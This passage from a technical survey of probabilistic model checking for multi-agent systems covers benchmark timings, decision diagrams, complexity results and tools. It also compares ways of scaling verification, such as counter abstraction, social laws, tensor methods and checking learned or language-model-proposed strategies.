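| Equilibrium | Radio channel, three users | 10,591 | 65.8 | 580 |
| Equilibrium | Radio channel, three users | 33,886 | 193 | 1,494 |

The computers were different, so small differences in running time mean little, but every large difference was a slowdown in 2026. In the service-provider model, value iteration ran for about four times as many rounds as before, which explains most of the slowdown, and the two largest versions no longer finished within two hours. The radio channel model needed 25 rounds in both years but took eight to nine times as long in 2026. Since the 2026 study reuses the older models, it does not show whether the tool could now handle larger ones.

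The radio protocol with a deadline gives the clearest series of results for three or more coalitions. The model with three users has 3,519 states and took 11 seconds, the one with four has 23,251 and took 76 seconds, and the one with five has 176,777 and took 466 seconds. Users rarely have a choice in this protocol, but they almost always do in the channel model. There, three users with 1,546 states took 148 seconds over ten steps, and four users with 15,936 states took almost an hour over five steps. From three users to four, the number of states rose tenfold and the time per state per step rose about fivefold.

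In almost all of these tests, solving the games takes most of the time. The largest service-provider model in 2020 took 43 seconds to build and 6,762 seconds to solve. The radio protocol with a deadline and 2.2 million states is an exception. Building that model took 58 seconds and searching its graph took 36 seconds, while solving the matrix games took only 9 seconds. The time to check a nested formula is the sum of the times for its parts. On the 16 × 16 grid, it took 4,664 seconds to find the states where two robots have an equilibrium with at most five steps in total, and another 25 seconds to compute the lowest probability of reaching those states that the robots can achieve as a team.

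The runs that fail in these studies run out of time. But with a third robot on a grid of moderate size, memory would probably be the first limit, as the estimate of 26 gigabytes suggests.

### Storing a model compactly

A decision diagram stores a table as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state and keeps identical parts only once. If a robot moves on a 1,024 × 1,024 grid whose right half is dangerous, a table marking each cell as safe or dangerous has more than a million entries. The diagram needs only one question, because the robot's row and column are written as 20 binary digits in total, and the first digit of the column shows which half the robot is in.

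Programs can add, multiply and compare whole diagrams without unpacking them. In a turn-based game, each round of value iteration multiplies the current values by the transition probabilities and takes a maximum or a minimum. A program can do both steps on diagrams, handling all states with the same structure together. Parker reports that researchers have extended these methods from Markov decision processes to turn-based games.

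He considers it unclear how to do the same for concurrent games, because linear programs and bimatrix games do not usually suit this kind of storage. A linear programming algorithm works on one small matrix at a time, and its steps depend on the numbers in that matrix. Two states with slightly different numbers may need different steps, so the program would have to unpack the diagram and treat the states separately. PRISM-games instead stores concurrent games as explicit lists of transitions.

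Diagrams can also lose their advantage in turn-based games. A diagram needs a separate end point for each distinct value it stores, so if the robots' chances differ slightly in every state, the diagram is at least as large as a plain list. Diagrams work best for models with many identical parts and few distinct numbers.

### Why a short description can be hard to check

A model checker takes a compact description of the system as input. With two robots, enlarging the grid from 12 × 12 to 24 × 24 can take a change to one number in the input file, but it multiplies the number of states by 16. A description with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states. Two robots on a 16 × 16 grid need 16 such variables, and a third robot adds only 8 more but multiplies the number of states by 256. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can therefore need time exponential in the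 length of the file.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of measuring difficulty for systems without probabilities. For imperfect information, it assumes memoryless strategies.

| What to check | Model given as a full list of states | Model given as a compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, agents see the full state | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
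| One step only, agents see the full state | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| One step only, imperfect information, objective reading | polynomial time | PSPACE |
| One step only, imperfect information, subjective reading | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy logic with knowledge, imperfect information | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

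EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no EXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so no method of storage can make ATL checking fast on every compact model. P^NEXP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for every".

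The entry for ATL with imperfect information corrects the earlier claim that this problem is NEXP-complete. The one-step entries show that complexity can depend heavily on what the agents are required to know. Under the subjective reading, the coalition's strategy has to work in every state that a member considers possible, not just the current one. There can be exponentially many such states, and the other members may observe something different in each, so even a one-step strategy can be an exponentially long table.

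The systems that He and colleagues study do not involve chance. Such systems are stochastic games in which every transition has probability 1, so there is little reason to expect the probabilistic problems to be easier. These results describe worst cases, however. The models in the PRISM-games tests also come from short files, but the tool solves them because they have millions of states at most.

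### Which tools handle which games

Parker counted several actively developed tools for turn-based stochastic games as of 2023, all of which accepted models in the PRISM-games language. Fewer tools support concurrent stochastic games. Brice and colleagues found none that supported private randomness, so they wrote their own solver. Other tools handle concurrent games without probabilities, and Gambit is a general program for finding equilibria in non-stochastic games.

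| Kind of game | Question | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, with chance | Guaranteed probabilities and rewards | PRISM-games, ePMC and others |
| Concurrent, with chance | Guaranteed results for a coalition that shares randomness | PRISM-games |
| Concurrent, with chance | Nash and correlated equilibria | PRISM-games |
| Concurrent, with chance | Probability of reaching a goal with private randomness | Solver by Brice and colleagues |
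| Concurrent, probabilities within intervals | Guaranteed results and robust equilibria for two players or coalitions | PRISM-games with He and Parker's extension |
| Concurrent, without chance | ATL, knowledge and strategy logic | MCMAS and its extension MCMAS-SLK |
| Concurrent, without chance | Nash equilibria | EVE, PRALINE, EAGLE |

A designer who doesn't need probabilities has more tools to choose from, but MCMAS mainly gives yes-or-no results. It can establish whether two robots are able to avoid a crash on every run, but it cannot distinguish a crash risk of one in a million from one in two.

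## How can larger systems be checked, and what is given up?

A method that can handle twenty robots must avoid listing all their joint states. Several methods do this, but each restricts the agents in the model or weakens the answer, and some do both.

### Counting identical agents

If all the robots in a swarm follow the same rules, a model checker can often track only how many of them are in each local state. Twenty robots with four local states each have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, joint states, but there are only 1,771 ways to distribute them over the four states. Counting helps less when there are few agents and many local states. Three robots on a 10 × 10 grid have a million joint positions and 171,700 distributions, so counting shrinks the model only by a factor of about six. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that this reduction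 works only for homogeneous swarms.

In *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) used this idea, known as counter abstraction, to check what a coalition can achieve when the total number of agents is unknown. All agents are copies of one template. What happens at a step depends on which actions the agents take, but not on how many agents take each one. An agent can also do nothing, which the others cannot notice.

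In an example adapted from earlier work, each agent's first move takes it to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. An agent in state 2 can then move to its goal unless an agent in state 1 blocks it at that step. A lone agent therefore succeeds with probability 1/2. If a hostile second agent moves at the same time, it lands in state 1 half the time and can then block forever, so the first agent's guaranteed probability of success falls to 1/4. With n agents, all hostile except the first, the guaranteed probability is 2⁻ⁿ, so no positive lower bound holds for every n. If all n agents cooperate, those in state 1 can stay idle, so at least one agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

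The procedure always gives an answer for formulas about finite runs. For other formulas it may end without one, and coalition operators cannot be nested.

Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, later allowed several types of agent, but without coalitions. They proved that no algorithm can decide every question about these swarms, so their tool, built on PRISM, checks an abstract model that contains every run of every possible swarm and perhaps some impossible runs. If the highest probability of a collision in the abstract model is 0.02, no real swarm exceeds 0.02. A result of 0.3 is inconclusive, because the impossible runs may have raised it above the true maximum. They applied the tool to robots moving along a track, robots foraging for food and the jamming of a radio channel.

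### Checking the parts separately

A user can also check agents one at a time, using assume-guarantee checking, if each depends on the others only in simple ways. Suppose robot 1 has to cross a corridor on a 10 × 10 grid. One check shows that robot 2 stays out of the corridor with probability at least 0.98, whatever robot 1 does. Another shows that robot 1 gets through with probability at least 0.95 if robot 2 stays out. Together they guarantee that robot 1 gets through with probability at least 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Each check covers 100 positions, compared with 10,000 for both robots together.

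The result is only a lower bound, because robot 1 might also get through when robot 2 is in the corridor. The user has to find an assumption that robot 2 can meet and that is strong enough to help robot 1. This is difficult if each robot keeps clear only as long as the other does, because neither robot can then be checked first.

Parker wrote in 2023 that progress on such methods was still limited in probabilistic model checking. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes a related non-probabilistic technique in which each robot has its own specification. The technique assumes that few robots depend on one another, so it may not scale to swarms.

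### Rules that let each agent plan alone

A social law, like a traffic rule, restricts what agents may do so that they do not get in each other's way. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) measure how well a law works with a number, α.

1. For each agent, solve the Markov decision process in which all the others follow a default, usually standing still. Let E be the agent's expected reward.
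2. Record all the actions that are optimal for the agent in each state of that process.
3. Let all the agents together choose among their recorded actions so that this agent does as badly as possible. Let F be its expected reward.
4. Take the smallest ratio F/E of any agent. This is α.

With α = 0.9, every agent gets at least 90% of what it would get if the others stood still.

For example, two agents in opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid want to swap places. Each has two shortest routes, and if they choose the same empty corner, they collide and get nothing. If a law allows only clockwise moves, each has one route left, and both arrive.

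Each agent now plans only its own actions. With five actions each, that means 5 choices per state instead of 5ⁿ. But the calculation of α still runs over the joint states, so it does not escape the growth. Fernandez and colleagues tested it with two agents on grids of two rows and up to n columns, where each step cost 1 and a collision cost 100. (They define α for positive rewards and note that a similar ratio is possible for costs.)

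When moves always succeeded, α was 1 for agents that kept to separate lanes, whether they drove in the same or opposite directions. It was low for agents swapping corners, because they could change lanes anywhere. A law that made them drive clockwise and change lanes as late as possible raised α to 1. When moves could fail, α was below 1 in every scenario.

A strict law can make agents safer but slower. An agent can count on α × E, so a law with α = 1 and E = 6 (product 6) is better for it than one with α = 0.5 and E = 10 (product 5), but worse than one with α = 0.8 and E = 10 (product 8). In another test, agents could move slowly at a cost of 2 per step, or quickly at a cost of 1 but with a risk of slipping. When fast moves succeeded with probability 0.6 or 0.8, a law that required slow driving helped agents in opposite lanes. For agents swapping corners clockwise, the law helped on short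 grids but hurt on long ones.

These guarantees hold only if every agent obeys the law and plans optimally under it. They do not cover a hijacked robot, and the paper leaves open whether an agent would gain by breaking the law.

### Multiplying instead of listing

If agents do not affect each other's movements, a program can multiply their probabilities. For example, if robot 1 stays in its zone with probability 0.9 and robot 2 with probability 0.8, both stay in their zones with probability 0.72. To calculate this for any pair of starting positions, the program needs one table per robot. For two robots with 1,000 positions each, that is 2,000 entries instead of a million. If a task can succeed in several ways, the program adds up several such products.

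In *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) store the values used in value iteration as a sum of products rather than as a full tensor (a table with one dimension per agent). For 20 agents with 100 positions each, the full table would take 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bytes. Each product takes about 16,000 bytes, and their tests needed at most 476 products, so the total is under 8 megabytes.

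The agents move in continuous space, which the method divides into cells. It subtracts a correction for the resulting error, so the result is a lower bound on the true probability. In the 20-agent test, each agent had to stay within an interval for one to seven steps, and the correction was 0.0717 per agent and step. By the paper's formulas, the bound cannot exceed (1 − 0.0717)²⁰, or about 0.23, for a single step, and about 0.05 for two. The method can handle 20 agents, but with cells this coarse its guarantee is very weak.

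The results were more useful for four robots delivering packages over 20 steps. With 1,200 cells for each of a robot's two coordinates, the correction was 0.0004 per coordinate and step. For three sets of starting positions, the guaranteed lower bounds on the probability that the robots complete the task were 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162.

All the agents cooperate in this method. Each chooses its action based on its own position and the progress of the shared task, so it has to be told about that progress. The search for strategies is heuristic, and the best strategy may do much better than the bound. Wang and colleagues leave for future work the tasks that require agents to interact.

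### Limiting the share of agents in one place

For a large fleet, it may be enough to know the fraction of agents in each state. The number of fractions does not depend on the size of the fleet, but in a finite fleet the fractions fluctuate. If a plan sends an average of 30% of the agents through a doorway with a limit of 30%, a large fleet will exceed the limit about half the time.

*Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) therefore also tracks the variance and leaves a safety margin. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with mean m and standard deviation σ exceeds m + d with probability at most σ²/(σ² + d²). To keep this bound at or below 0.4, d must be at least 1.22σ. If the agents move independently, a fleet of 100 can send about 25% of its agents through the doorway on average, and a fleet of 10 only about 16%.

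Their first test has up to 100 agents on a 6 × 6 grid with a wall that has three openings. At least 30% of the agents must be at a target at some chosen time, with probability at least 0.9. At each step up to then, the probability that more than 30% of them crowd into the same opening must not exceed 0.4. The next table gives the highest crowding rate in 500 simulated trials.

| Agents | Plan based on averages alone | Plan with safety margin |
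|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The margin lowered the reward by less than 5%. With 10 agents, the method found no plan that passed its own test, although the plan it returned met both requirements in the simulations. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution, so its bounds are often too conservative.

In a second test, at most half of a fleet of electric cars could charge fast at the same time, and the probability of breaking this limit had to stay at or below 0.3. With 50, 100 and 200 cars, the plans with a margin broke the charging limit in at most 8% of trials at any step, compared with about 50% for plans based on averages.

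The limits apply to each step separately, so the chance of at least one violation during a run can be higher than the limit for any single step. The calculated mean and variance are also approximate. Fu and Dubey prove a guarantee that allows for this error, but it requires proven bounds on the error, whereas their tables give approximate margins and simulation results. The method also assumes that all agents follow the same strategy and that their random outcomes are independent. A storm that slows every robot at once would violate the second assumption.

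### Checking strategies that a program has learned

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error and can handle larger problems than model checking, but it gives no guarantee. Parker suggests training the agents and then verifying their strategies. Once the coalition's strategies are fixed, verifying them only requires solving a Markov decision process for its opponents.

Suppose the evader from the earlier game has learned to go left with probability 0.6. The guard's best reply is to always go left. The evader's escape probability v then satisfies v = 0.4 + 0.3v, so v ≈ 0.571, whereas the best strategy guarantees 0.667. The check gives the learned strategy's exact value against the worst-case opponent, which is a lower bound on what the evader could achieve.

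The check still has to cover all the joint states. If there are too many, the user can fix the opponents' strategies too and simulate the system, but the resulting estimate holds only for those opponents. Trained controllers also often work with continuous positions, and Parker lists continuous state spaces among the problems that probabilistic model checking has not yet fully solved.

A neural network can also be part of the model. Parker describes an extension of concurrent games in which networks carry out tasks such as perception. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a framework that includes the uncertainty of learned perception when verifying the whole system, with applications to mobile robots and a system that monitors driver attention. For example, if a camera misses a person in 2% of tests, the model can include a 0.02 probability of a miss. The model checker then verifies the controller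 assuming that this rate also holds in use, but it does not verify that the network will recognise people in new surroundings.

A learned program can also suggest strategies for a model checker to test. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* does this for natural strategies, the short rule lists described earlier, in games without probabilities. The language model Qwen3-32B reads a description of the game and proposes a rule list for each coalition member. The model checker VITAMIN accepts the lists only if they achieve the goal whatever the other agents do. If VITAMIN rejects them, the language model may get feedback and another try.

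The paper reports 92% accuracy on 1,411 test problems. The errors were 41 proposals that the checker rejected and 72 cases in which the language model proposed nothing although some strategy existed. Some of those 72 responses may have been correct, because the paper tested only whether a strategy of any size existed. None of the errors produced a false guarantee.

An existing exhaustive search tool took 0.8 seconds for a game with 6 states and 312.5 seconds for one with 12, and ran out of time at 14. The new method took about 70 seconds for 6 states and about 200 seconds for a game with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a limit of 100 on the size of the rule list. But exhaustive search can prove that no rule list within the limit works. If the language model fails to find such a list, one may still exist, unless the coalition has no winning strategy of any size.

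### What each method can still guarantee

The methods with numerical results for 20 or more agents all assume that every agent follows the plan. The methods that allow hostile agents need either identical agents, a small model or a good assumption about the other agents.

| Method | Largest system reported | Hostile agents | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter abstraction for coalitions | Any number of agents from one template | Yes | Yes or no for every size; sometimes no answer |
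| Counter abstraction for swarms | Any number of agents of a few types | No coalitions; covers all possible behaviour | Bounds; sometimes no answer |
| Assume-guarantee checking | No size given by Parker | Yes, if they keep to the assumptions | Bounds |
| Social laws | 2 agents on a two-row grid | No | Worst case among agents that obey, exact up to rounding |
| Tensor method | 20 agents for 7 steps; 4 robots for 20 steps | No | Lower bounds |
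| Population limits | 100 agents on a grid; 200 cars | No | Approximate margins and simulation estimates |
| Exhaustive check of a learned strategy | Limited by the number of joint states | Yes | Exact for that strategy; a lower bound for the best one |
| Simulation of learned strategies | Limited by simulation time | Only those the user programs | Estimates |
| Strategies proposed by a language model | 50 states, coalition of 11 | Yes | Proven "yes", without probabilities; failure usually proves nothing |
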